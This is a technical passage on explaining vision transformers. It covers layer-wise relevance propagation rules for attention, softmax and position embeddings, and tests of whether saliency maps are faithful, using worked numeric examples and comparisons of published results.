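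### Why the basic rule fails in attention

In the example of the blank wall, token 4 entered the last layer as (0, 0), gave half its attention to token 1 and half to itself, and came out as (2, 0). Its contribution to the cat logit is 0.5, all of it in the first channel. The layer computed that channel as

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2,

which is attention weight times value, summed over the two tokens. In an ordinary linear layer, the first factor would be a trained weight and the values would receive all the relevance. Here both factors depend on the image. If we apply the basic rule once to the values and once to the attention weights, each side receives 0.5, and the total has doubled.

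*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proves that this rule does not in general conserve relevance in a matrix product. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the total relevance it assigns is twice the incoming relevance, apart from the effect of the stabilizer.

The softmax that produces the attention weights isn't linear either. It also behaves as if it had a bias, because it turns N zeros into N weights of 1/N. Normalization layers divide by a number that depends on the token, and position vectors and biases affect the output but don't come from any pixel.

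Residual connections can also make the relevance scores unstable. Suppose a channel holds 100 before a layer, the layer adds −99, and the result of 1 has a relevance of 1. The basic rule assigns 100 to the residual connection and −99 to the layer's output. These sum to 1, as they should, but the two large values are then propagated separately, and a small relative error in either can be larger than the total.

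*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application, used LRP to measure how relevant each attention head in a transformer was. It avoided part of the problem by stopping at the layer that contained the heads instead of continuing to the input.

### Combining relevance with attention gradients

Attention rollout is a common way to follow attention through many layers. For each layer, it averages the heads' attention matrices and adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers, and the class token's row of the product gives one number per patch. Like raw attention weights, the map ignores the value vectors and is the same for every class. In the class-token example, a rollout over the last layer is brightest at token 2, which contributed nothing to the cat score.

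Chefer and colleagues keep the matrix product of rollout but change what goes into it:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 for the explained class, and pass it down with a rule that counts only positive products of input and weight.
2. In each layer, multiply the relevance R of every attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight.
3. Set negative products to zero, average over the heads, add the identity matrix, and multiply the matrices of all layers.

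The matrix for one layer is the identity matrix plus the mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺, where A holds the attention weights, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ⁺ sets negative values to zero.

To keep the sum correct in step 1, they rescale the two shares at every matrix product and residual connection so that they add up to the incoming relevance. In the product, each factor gets half. In the residual example, the shares of 100 and −99 become 100/199 and 99/199, or about 0.503 and 0.497. This solves the numerical problem, but it changes the layer's share from negative to positive.

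This conservation does not hold for the final map. Applied to the last attention layer of the class-token example, with the MLP left out, the method gives the four patches 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.08. Token 3, which lowers the cat score by 0.4, gets the same value, 0, as token 2, which has no effect. The four values add up to 0.38, whereas the starting relevance was 1 and the patches' actual contributions add up to 0.2.

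Achtibat and colleagues object that the map approximates a mean squared relevance, because the relevance of an attention weight already contains something close to its gradient. If that relevance were exactly weight times gradient, multiplying by the gradient again would give the weight times the squared gradient, which is never negative. The method doesn't compute exactly this, because it uses a positive-only rule. Either way, the map's values can rank patches but can't divide the logit among them.

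### Treating attention weights as constants

A simpler answer is to extend the frozen scale to attention. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, start from gradient times input and ask where its sum goes wrong in a transformer. Normalization is one place, for the reason already given. Attention is the other. If the matching scores q and the tokens x both average to zero under the attention weights, the input relevances of a head add up to

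Σ R(outputs) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j,

where f is the class score, y_j is output token j, and Cov_j is the covariance under the weights that token j gives to its inputs. The extra term comes from a token's effect on the attention it attracts, which also made gradient times token add up to −0.28 instead of 0.33 in the attention-pooling example. The difference is the covariance between the tokens' matching scores and their cat scores, which is negative because attention favoured a token that lowers the cat score. It counts once there, not twice, because the pooling query is a learned constant and receives no relevance.

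Ali and colleagues remove the extra term by holding the attention weights fixed during the backward pass. Attention is then a linear layer whose weights happen to differ from image to image, and the basic rule sends all the relevance to the values. For token 4 in the wall example, the value of token 1 receives

(0.5 × 4 / 2) × 0.5 = 0.5,

and token 4's own value receives nothing. With the contributions that the other tokens already had, the four tokens entering the layer get 1.5, 0, −0.5 and 0. They add up to 1, and they match the split by origin that we found earlier by hand.

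In code, this takes one `detach` on the attention weights and one on each normalization divisor, followed by ordinary gradient times input. The backward pass often takes slightly less compute than a normal one because gradients flow through fewer paths.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the relevances with the output score on two trained models, one that classifies film reviews and one that reads handwritten digits. With the new relevances, the sum followed the score closely. With gradient times input it did not, and for the digits it was almost anticorrelated with the score. They attribute the small remaining errors to biases in the linear layers. Arras and colleagues point out that this early version has no rule for the activation function in the MLP, which may be another cause. If that function is a GELU, plain gradients use its slope where LRP uses the ratio of its output to its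 input, and this also changes the sum.

Treating the attention weights as constants means that the queries and keys receive no relevance. The method shows that token 4's evidence came from patch 1, but not why token 4 attended to patch 1.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues include that second path. They first split the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value, based on Shapley values. Because the product is zero if either factor is zero, the factor added first contributes nothing and the one added second contributes the whole product. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor half.

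The half on the attention side then has to pass through the softmax. Their rule is

R(e_i) = e_i (R(α_i) − α_i Σ_j R(α_j)),

where e_i is the matching score of token i before the softmax and α_i its weight afterwards. The rule comes from approximating the softmax by a linear function at the actual scores. The constant term of that approximation acts as a bias and takes the rest of the relevance. From the matching scores, relevance continues to the queries and keys, again in halves.

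Suppose both matching scores in the wall example are 1, so both weights are 0.5. The weight on token 1 has a relevance of 0.25 and the weight on token 4 has none. The rule assigns a relevance of 1 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.125 to token 1's score and 1 × (0 − 0.125) = −0.125 to token 4's score.

| Rule for token 4's relevance of 0.5 | Values | Attention side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule for both factors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
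| Constant attention weights | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP, before the softmax | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| AttnLRP, after the softmax | 0.25 | 0.125 and −0.125 | 0.25 |

The relevance that the softmax step passes on sums to zero, and its bias has absorbed half of token 4's relevance. The split between tokens also depends on the overall level of the matching scores, which doesn't affect the attention weights. If the scores were 2 and 2, the weights would not change, but the scores would receive relevance of 0.25 and −0.25. Adding a constant to all scores changes how the tokens share the relevance that passes through the softmax, but never the total.

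When one token takes nearly all the attention, the softmax output barely changes with its inputs, and the bias term absorbs nearly all the relevance sent through the softmax. The half of the relevance sent along the value path still gets through, so the method doesn't break down.

Achtibat and colleagues advise against spreading the bias's share over the matching scores to make the relevance sum correctly. A score near zero could then receive sizeable relevance, and the next rule down divides by that score. On a Llama 2 language model, this version and one that passes relevance straight through the softmax both produced values of up to about 10¹⁵ in magnitude. Values from AttnLRP and from treating the attention weights as constant stayed between −4 and 4.

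For vision transformers, they found that the basic rule gives noisy maps, so they used the gamma rule in the MLPs and the patch embedding, the linear map that turns pixels into the first tokens. This improved the maps far more than propagating relevance through the softmax did. To score the maps, they masked pixels from least to most relevant and then the reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the class logit, where a larger area is better. On ViT-B/16, treating the attention weights as constants scored 2.53 with the basic rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. Propagating relevance through the softmax as well raised the score to 6.19. The softmax step brought a larger gain in a language model, from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text. For vision transformers, they recommend skipping this step if speed matters.

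### Relevance that belongs to a position

At the bottom of the network, each token is the sum of a patch embedding and a position vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers left out the second part. Their method, PA-LRP, treats the input as pairs of patch and position and applies the basic rule to the addition:

R(P_i) = P_i · R(z_i) / (P_i + E_i),

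plus a small stabilizer in the denominator, where E_i is the patch embedding, P_i the position vector and z_i their sum. If a channel holds 3 from the patch and 1 from the position and has a relevance of 0.8, the patch gets 0.6 and the position 0.2. A map that counts only the patch part loses the 0.2. This is the content of their lemma that ignoring position vectors added at the input breaks conservation.

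Ali and colleagues summed relevance over the tokens after the position vectors had been added, and at that point none has been lost. Some is lost in the next step, on the way to the pixels.

Some newer transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer instead. For these models, PA-LRP assigns half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key to the rotation. This requires a method that sends relevance through the softmax, as AttnLRP does. If a method treats the attention weights as constant, no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the rotation always receives zero.

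On DeiT, a family of vision transformers, Bakish and colleagues found that maps of positional relevance alone were about as good as AttnLRP's and covered more of the object. Adding both parts raised the overlap with object outlines from 50.1% to 51.4% mIoU for the base model. The combined maps also did better when the least relevant pixels were masked first, but results were mixed when the most relevant were masked first.

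A patch's position vector is the same in every image, so the relevance assigned to it reflects how the model used the fact that something was at that place. Painting this relevance over the patch makes it look like evidence from the patch's pixels. For an auditor, separate maps for position and pixel content would be safer than one combined map.

The values in Bakish and colleagues' final map don't sum to the logit either. They prove conservation for their rotary rules, but they build the map by adding only the positive relevances over channels and layers. Leaving out the negative relevances keeps useful positional signals from cancelling out, and it improved their scores on a sentiment task by about 7%.

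### Four operations and what reaches the pixels

Swin and other hierarchical transformers need more rules because they shrink the token grid between stages or restrict attention to windows. HiLRP (Nishankar and colleagues) sorts all these operations into four types, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each architecture.

| Type of operation | Examples | What happens to relevance |
|---|---|---|
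| Linear map | query and value matrices, pooling, merging of patches | epsilon or gamma rule |
| Product of two image-dependent factors | attention weights times values | one factor is constant, the other receives everything |
| Normalization or gate | softmax, layer normalization | the divisor or gate is constant |
| Reordering | splitting into heads, shifting windows | each value keeps its relevance |

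Swin's patch merging, for instance, joins the vectors of four neighbouring tokens into one long vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix. This is a reordering followed by a linear map, so it needs no rule of its own. If every step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps. Applying the method to a new network then only requires labelling its operations, unless one falls outside the four types and needs an extra rule. MobileViT-v2 has such an operation, a normalization over the whole image grid, which the method doesn't yet cover properly.

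HiLRP treats attention weights as constants. In an ablation on 200 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that this kept 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29. On ViT-B, the softmax rule located objects better, but the error in its relevance sum was more than twice as large. They call the softmax rule's result a sharpened heuristic instead of a decomposition of the logit.

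The 0.29 is consistent with the conservation proofs of Achtibat and colleagues, which cover the matrix product and the normalization layers. In the softmax, the bias absorbs part of the relevance, and they count this part as preserved because they treat a bias as one more input. Their perturbation scores depend on the order of the pixels, not on the total. But a reader who wants patch values that add up to the logit can't use relevance absorbed by a bias. Losses probably build up with depth, since half of the relevance entering the attention step in every layer goes to the softmax. For a vision transformer, treating the attention weights as constant seems the better choice, because it loses 0.13 points out of 6.19 on the perturbation test and keeps far more of the sum.

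Nishankar and colleagues then measured how much relevance reaches the input of five networks, averaged over 100 images. A value of 1 means that this relevance sums to the logit. The comparison method applies AttnLRP's rules inside the attention blocks and uses raw gradients for any operation without a rule.

| Network | AttnLRP with raw gradients elsewhere | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
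| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zeros occur because the extension applies ordinary differentiation to normalization layers, which also made gradient times activation sum to zero at the classifier. A map from such a pass does not divide up the score at all, so the new rules are an improvement.

The method loses most of the logit on four of the five networks, although the paper's title describes its attribution as "conservation-valid". Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this, claiming exact conservation only between tokens. They give the range at the pixels as one sixth to four fifths, but the 0.13 for EfficientViT-B1 is closer to one eighth. The exact results, correct to about one part in 10¹¹, come from a reference implementation of the individual operations, whereas the table comes from full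 pretrained networks.

They blame the loss on the gamma rule in the patch embedding and the early convolutions. But the formula they print conserves the incoming relevance apart from the stabilizer, so it doesn't explain the loss. Biases probably contribute, since the method doesn't redistribute the relevance that biases absorb. On EfficientViT-B2, total relevance grows sharply as γ approaches zero, while on Swin and PVT it is conserved at every setting of γ.

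If every pixel lost the same fraction of its relevance, the map would only be fainter, and rescaling would hide the loss. But biases differ from unit to unit, so some patches may lose much more than others. The easiest precaution is to stop at the first token grid, just above the patch embedding. This gives one relevance value per patch, which is all a token map can show, and avoids the step that Nishankar and colleagues hold responsible for the loss.

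### Rules for every operation in the code

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) go one level lower and write rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as additions and matrix products. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the graph that PyTorch records for computing gradients, so it needs no changes to the model.

This graph doesn't store everything LRP needs. The gradient of a sum doesn't depend on the two numbers added, so PyTorch doesn't keep them, but LRP needs them to split the sum's relevance. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then completes the split.

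DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, including every operation in ViT-B/16. On that model, with the softmax skipped, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a perturbation test. However, a covered operation only has a rule, and that rule can be questionable. Lee and Millan Arias's example rule for additions divides relevance in proportion to absolute size. For the residual connection with 100 and −99, this gives 0.503 and 0.497, the same result as the rescaling by Chefer and colleagues. Bach and colleagues used this kind of split as their example of a bad rule.

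### Starting from a single token

LRP can start from quantities other than a class logit. Nishankar and colleagues also start it from the similarity between an image's vector and that of its mirror image, which shows what the model relies on to recognize the two as the same. Achtibat and colleagues start it from a single neuron in a language model that responds to text about cold places, to find the words that activate the neuron.

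Relevance can be carried back from the local logit of one final token in the same way. For token 4 in the wall example, this logit is 2.25, of which 0.25 is the classifier's bias. With the basic rule at the classifier and constant attention weights, the remaining 2 passes through the last layer to token 1, and token 4's patch receives nothing. A class activation map places this value on the wall, while the backward pass assigns it to patch 1.

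Repeating this for every token and dividing by four, as the mean pooling does, gives a table of where each contribution appears and where it came from.

| Painted at | From patch 1 | From patch 2 | From patch 3 | From patch 4 | Token contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Token 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
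| Sum | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the class activation map, and the bottom row is the result of starting LRP from the class logit. The other rows add up to the bottom row because the rules pass on relevance in fixed proportions, so starting from all tokens at once gives the sum of the separate passes. The method of Chefer and colleagues removes negative values during propagation, so its rows don't add up this way. In a network that normalizes after pooling, every row must use the scale of the pooled vector, or the rows won't add up to the logit.

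In a real network, the table has one row per final token, and each row takes one backward pass. That means 49 passes for Swin's final grid and 196 for a ViT with 16-pixel patches. An auditor rarely needs every row. For the car classifier with a bright patch of road, the row for that token is enough. If its relevance falls on the road, the model has probably learned the shortcut. If it falls on the car, the road token contains evidence that attention moved there from the car.

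The row's total should be close to the token's local logit minus the bias. The larger the missing share, the less we can conclude from the row. If only a fifth of the score reaches the patches, the other four fifths could have come from either the car or the road.

Treating attention weights as constant also ignores how the image determines those weights. Suppose the road token collects evidence from the car only because the road's texture produces a query that matches car tokens. The row would assign all the relevance to the car, yet changing the road surface could still remove the evidence. Covering the car and the road in turn would reveal this dependence, and the row can be used to choose the few patches to cover.

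## Testing whether a map reflects the model

Covering a patch shows how the score would change without it, whereas a token contribution or a relevance value is a share of the score the model computed. The two numbers can be very different for the same patch. Most tests of saliency maps compare a map with the effects of removing something, so a map can fail them and still divide the score correctly among the patches.

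### When removing either patch changes nothing

Suppose a model uses attention pooling, and an image has two patches that show the same cat's ear, both with the final token (4, 0). The tokens are identical, so each gets an attention weight of 0.5, the pooled vector is (4, 0) and the cat logit is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Each token contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the logit.

If token 1 is masked so that the query can't attend to it, softmax gives token 2 all the weight. The pooled vector is still (4, 0), and the logit stays at 4.25. Masking only token 2 doesn't change the pooled vector or the logit either. Masking both tokens leaves only the bias and lowers the logit by 4.

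The contribution of 2 describes how the model arrived at its score. The removal effect of 0 is also correct, because one ear is enough for this model. An auditor who covers one patch of road at a time could wrongly conclude that a car classifier ignores roads, when any one patch would be enough to trigger the shortcut.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, note that an image can contain the same information in several places. Their method, SEAMS, therefore looks for a small region that preserves the model's output on its own. If either ear is enough, for example, the search has no unique answer. On a small vision transformer, masks from different random starts had an average overlap of 0.62, where identical masks would score 1. Redundant evidence or noise in the search could explain the differences.

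### LRP compared with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each input in turn and records how far the output falls. This takes one run of the model per input, so a method that approximates it in a single backward pass would be useful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LRP does this.

AttnLRP's rule for products splits relevance equally between the two factors. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Leave-one-out gives 24 for every input in both cases, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. These effects add up to 72, three times the output, so they can't be shares of it.

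You and colleagues built two networks for handwritten digits that used attention without softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP maps of the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. The maps' correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two products, which rules out this reordering, but some vision transformers use linear attention, which allows both orders.

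The second experiment used BERT, a language model, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on longer reviews (IMDB). It compared AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the softmax, with the rule that treats attention weights as constants. The removal gap in the table is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first. A larger gap is better.

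| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation mainly to its softmax rule, which can spread relevance over inputs that contain no evidence and uses a linear approximation that can miss the effect of removing an input completely. When they treated the attention weights as constant, one layer at a time, the correlation improved most in the middle and late layers. But this change also removes the equal split of relevance between attention weights and values, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect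 of the softmax.

The table also shows a weakness of leave-one-out as a reference. On long reviews, both versions of LRP have about twice the removal gap of leave-one-out. A long review probably states its verdict several times, so removing any one word has little effect, as with the two ears. A ranking based on these small effects is a poor guide to which words matter when many are removed together.

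### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion curves remove or restore many patches in order of their map values, so they can detect redundant evidence once enough of it is gone. Their main weakness is that the result depends on what replaces the missing patches.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They replaced patches with extreme dark or bright values outside the range of the test scans, or with the lowest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which stops the transformer from attending to the patch. The table gives the area under the confidence curve during deletion, where lower is better.

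| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method does much better than a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. The model's confidence collapses wherever the patches are placed, probably because it was not trained on such scans. Attention masking separates the methods clearly, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which weights attention by its gradients, still tie on the full deletion curve. Rollout leads over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117) and Grad-CAM leads on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), but the confidence intervals overlap. The study covers one model with 57% accuracy, so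 its ranking may not hold elsewhere.

The test also favours maps that depend on the class. Raw attention from the last layer scored 0.407, much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all classes, using absolute gradients, the score worsened to 0.475. Gradient methods therefore owe part of their advantage in such comparisons to the class information they use.

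Su and Luo (2026) report clearer differences on ViT-B/16 in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. Their method, BiCAM, multiplies attention weights by the match between value vectors and the gradient, adds the results over the last eight layers, and keeps negative values. They set all 196 patches to zero one by one, from least to most important, then repeat this in reverse order. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves, where higher is better.

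| Method | ImageNet | VOC, several classes per image | COCO, several classes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AG-CAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

On ImageNet, BiCAM's lead comes entirely from how it ranks the unimportant patches. When the most important patches are removed first, AG-CAM lowers the curve slightly more than BiCAM does (0.161 against 0.165).

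BiCAM's results also show that a setting can improve faithfulness while reducing overlap with the object. Raising the softmax temperature from 2 to 3, which softens the attention weights further, increased the patch-removal score from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered the IoU on VOC from 0.370 to 0.206. Su and Luo kept the temperature at 2.

Two removal tests can also give different results for the same maps. Trędowicz and colleagues compared AttnLRP with another LRP variant, C-LRP, on ViT-B/16. When pixels were removed from least to most relevant and replaced by an average value, the two methods scored almost the same, 54.8 and 55.7. The second test kept only the most relevant 10% of pixels and filled the rest with estimated values plus noise. The model's probability for the class was then 54.8% with AttnLRP and 30.8% with C-LRP. SEAMS came first on both tests, but it searches directly for pixels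 that preserve the output, and it took about 49 seconds per image.

Retraining the model on the altered images avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker and colleagues did this in a benchmark cited by Poolpol and colleagues, and several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. But retraining produces a new model, which may learn to use evidence that the original model ignored.

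### Faithfulness Correlation

Faithfulness Correlation alters random sets of pixels in an image and correlates each set's total map value with the resulting change in the model's output. Nishankar and colleagues computed it for 118 combinations of model and method in the benchmark that accompanies HiLRP. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while a typical spread between images was 0.23. They conclude that modern vision transformers are so robust to masking that the measure can't separate good maps from bad ones.

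The settings may matter more than the architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports the same range and describes how it was computed. Each of the 20 runs per image altered 224 features, less than 0.5% of the image's 50,176 pixels. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had values just as close to zero (−0.024 to 0.054). Altering so few pixels may barely change any model's output, which leaves little to correlate. Su and Luo removed patches until none were left, and found clear differences between methods. The two results are therefore compatible, and the near-zero values don't show that removal tests in general fail on vision transformers.

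### Pointing at the object

The Pointing Game counts how often the brightest pixel of a map falls on the object. Nishankar and colleagues used it to compare HiLRP with 14 other methods on 10 architectures. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on Swin-B but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention. HiLRP scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same models, but on the plain ViT-B it scored 0.70, behind Grad-CAM's 0.93.

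The Pointing Game is easy to pass when the objects are large and central. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports that a randomly placed point scores about 0.61, so Grad-CAM did worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2. It also reports a stricter measure, the share of the map's total brightness inside the object's outline, on which a random map scores 0.18. VarGrad, the other method in the table, measures how much the pixel gradients vary when noise is added to the image.

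| Network | Grad-CAM, Pointing Game | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | VarGrad, share inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

A perfect 1.00 on Swin thus goes with a map that puts about half of its brightness outside the object.

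Nishankar and colleagues found that a blob in the centre of the image, identical for every photograph, had the best average precision and IoU of all the maps they tested. The extended AttnLRP maps scored between 0.80 and 0.98 in the Pointing Game even though their relevance summed to zero or to three times the logit instead of to the logit.

The two papers disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The HiLRP paper says that linear attention leaves no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* disproves this by finding a 7 by 7 map, the same size as Swin's. It instead attributes the failure to flatter features, whose relative variation across the grid averaged 0.29 over 20 images, compared with 0.56 for Swin. This explanation remains a hypothesis.

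Agreement between the two papers adds little evidence, because they share a lead author and most of their Pointing Game scores are identical. One reports using 100 images for this comparison, and the other reports using 1,000.

Rankings of methods also transfer poorly between architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, the rank correlation between pairs of its eight networks averaged 0.35, where 1 means the same order. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

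### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) introduced a test that doesn't require object outlines or removing parts of the image. It replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. A map that hardly changes can't reflect what the model learned. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) summarize the finding as showing that some image explanations depend on neither the model nor the data.

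Raw attention from the last layer fails a simple version of this test, because randomizing only the classifier doesn't affect the attention weights. HiLRP's maps pass, according to Nishankar and colleagues. But passing is only weak evidence that a map reflects the model. In a class-token model, the grid of values w·h_i over the final patch tokens changes completely when w is randomized, although those tokens contribute nothing to the score. A correct map flipped from left to right would also pass, since it changes exactly as much as the original. Grad-CAM depends on the weights too, but it still highlighted the strip that the masked VGG-16 couldn't use.

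### Agreement with Shapley values

Shapley values consider every combination of patches, which lets them handle redundant evidence. If U(S) is the score when only the patches in set S are present, the Shapley value of patch i among n patches is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)],

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i. Besides the familiar sum (the full score minus the score with no patches), Cai lists three conditions, and only this formula satisfies all four:

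- A patch that never changes the score gets zero.
- Two patches with the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- If a score is a weighted sum of two others, so are its values.

In the two-ear example, U without the bias is 0 with no patches and 4 with either ear or both. The first ear added raises U by 4 and the second adds 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each ear a Shapley value of 2. Here the Shapley values match the contributions, while leave-one-out gives zero for both ears.

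Nishankar and colleagues compared maps with sampled Shapley values of image segments, using rank correlation.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |

The margin of error is about 0.06 on each figure, so HiLRP clearly beats Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT-B2. Even the best agreement is moderate. Computing U(S) for the reference means running the model on images with missing segments, so the reference values depend on what replaces those segments, as deletion scores do. Even exact Shapley values would differ somewhat from LRP, because LRP explains only the complete image.

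### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether the values of a map can show how the model would respond to a change in the input. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the output for the input x minus the average output over a chosen set of baseline inputs X.
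- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both.

The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black image does when the question is about a slightly brighter patch. The class of possible models must also be able to represent almost any combination of behaviour near x and behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

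Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. They measure how often the user is right under each hypothesis, for the least favourable model, and prove that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

Even with a single feature, an attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't determine whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output. With a baseline of x = 0, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output at x minus the output at 0. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 2x − 4·max(0, x − 0.75), which rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the feature's attribution at x = 1 is 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g.

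The gradients, 1 and −2, distinguish the two functions, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that simple local methods can be more reliable than complete ones for such questions. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so complete methods might do better on a trained network than on g. But they also report average-case failures, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets.

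### Do class activation maps and LRP meet the assumptions?

For a model with mean pooling and one linear layer, the theorem does not apply to the class activation map as long as the question is about the final tokens. The score is linear in those tokens, and Bilodeau and colleagues exclude linear models because most methods explain them correctly.

Questions about pixels are different because they also involve the rest of the network, which is highly nonlinear. The map's values sum to the logit minus the classifier's bias, and that bias is generally not the model's output for any chosen baseline image, so the map is not complete in the theorem's sense. But the theorem doesn't imply that incomplete methods are reliable, and the map of the blank wall failed in the same way when it gave a patch with no evidence a contribution of 0.5.

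LRP also falls outside the definitions of Bilodeau and colleagues. They treat an attribution as a function of the model's input-output behaviour, the baseline and the example, but LRP also depends on how the network arranges its computation, as the product 2 × 3 × 4 shows. Taimeskhanov and Garreau add that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model always outputs 3, its features have no effect and should get zero, but completeness requires their attributions to add up to 3. LRP avoids this when biases keep their own share of the score.

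That share matters for the function g. When g is written as a small ReLU network, g(1) = 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1, where the 0.25 comes from a unit that computes x − 0.75. The basic rule gives the first term a relevance of 2, which all goes to x, and the second a relevance of −1. Because the second term's unit has a bias of −0.75, x receives (1/0.25) × (−1) = −4 from it and the bias receives 3. The total for x is 2 − 4 = −2, which has the correct sign because the output falls as x rises.

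| Function | Slope at x = 1 | LRP, bias keeps its share | LRP, bias share given to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Giving the bias's share to x makes the relevance add up to the output, but it also removes the only difference between the two functions. So a map that sums exactly to the score isn't necessarily better at predicting how changing the image would affect the score.

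### Replies to the theorem

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes attributing to groups of features instead. For the two ears, treating both patches as one group gives a share of 4 and a removal effect of 4, so the two measures agree again. Finding the right groups in a real image is difficult.

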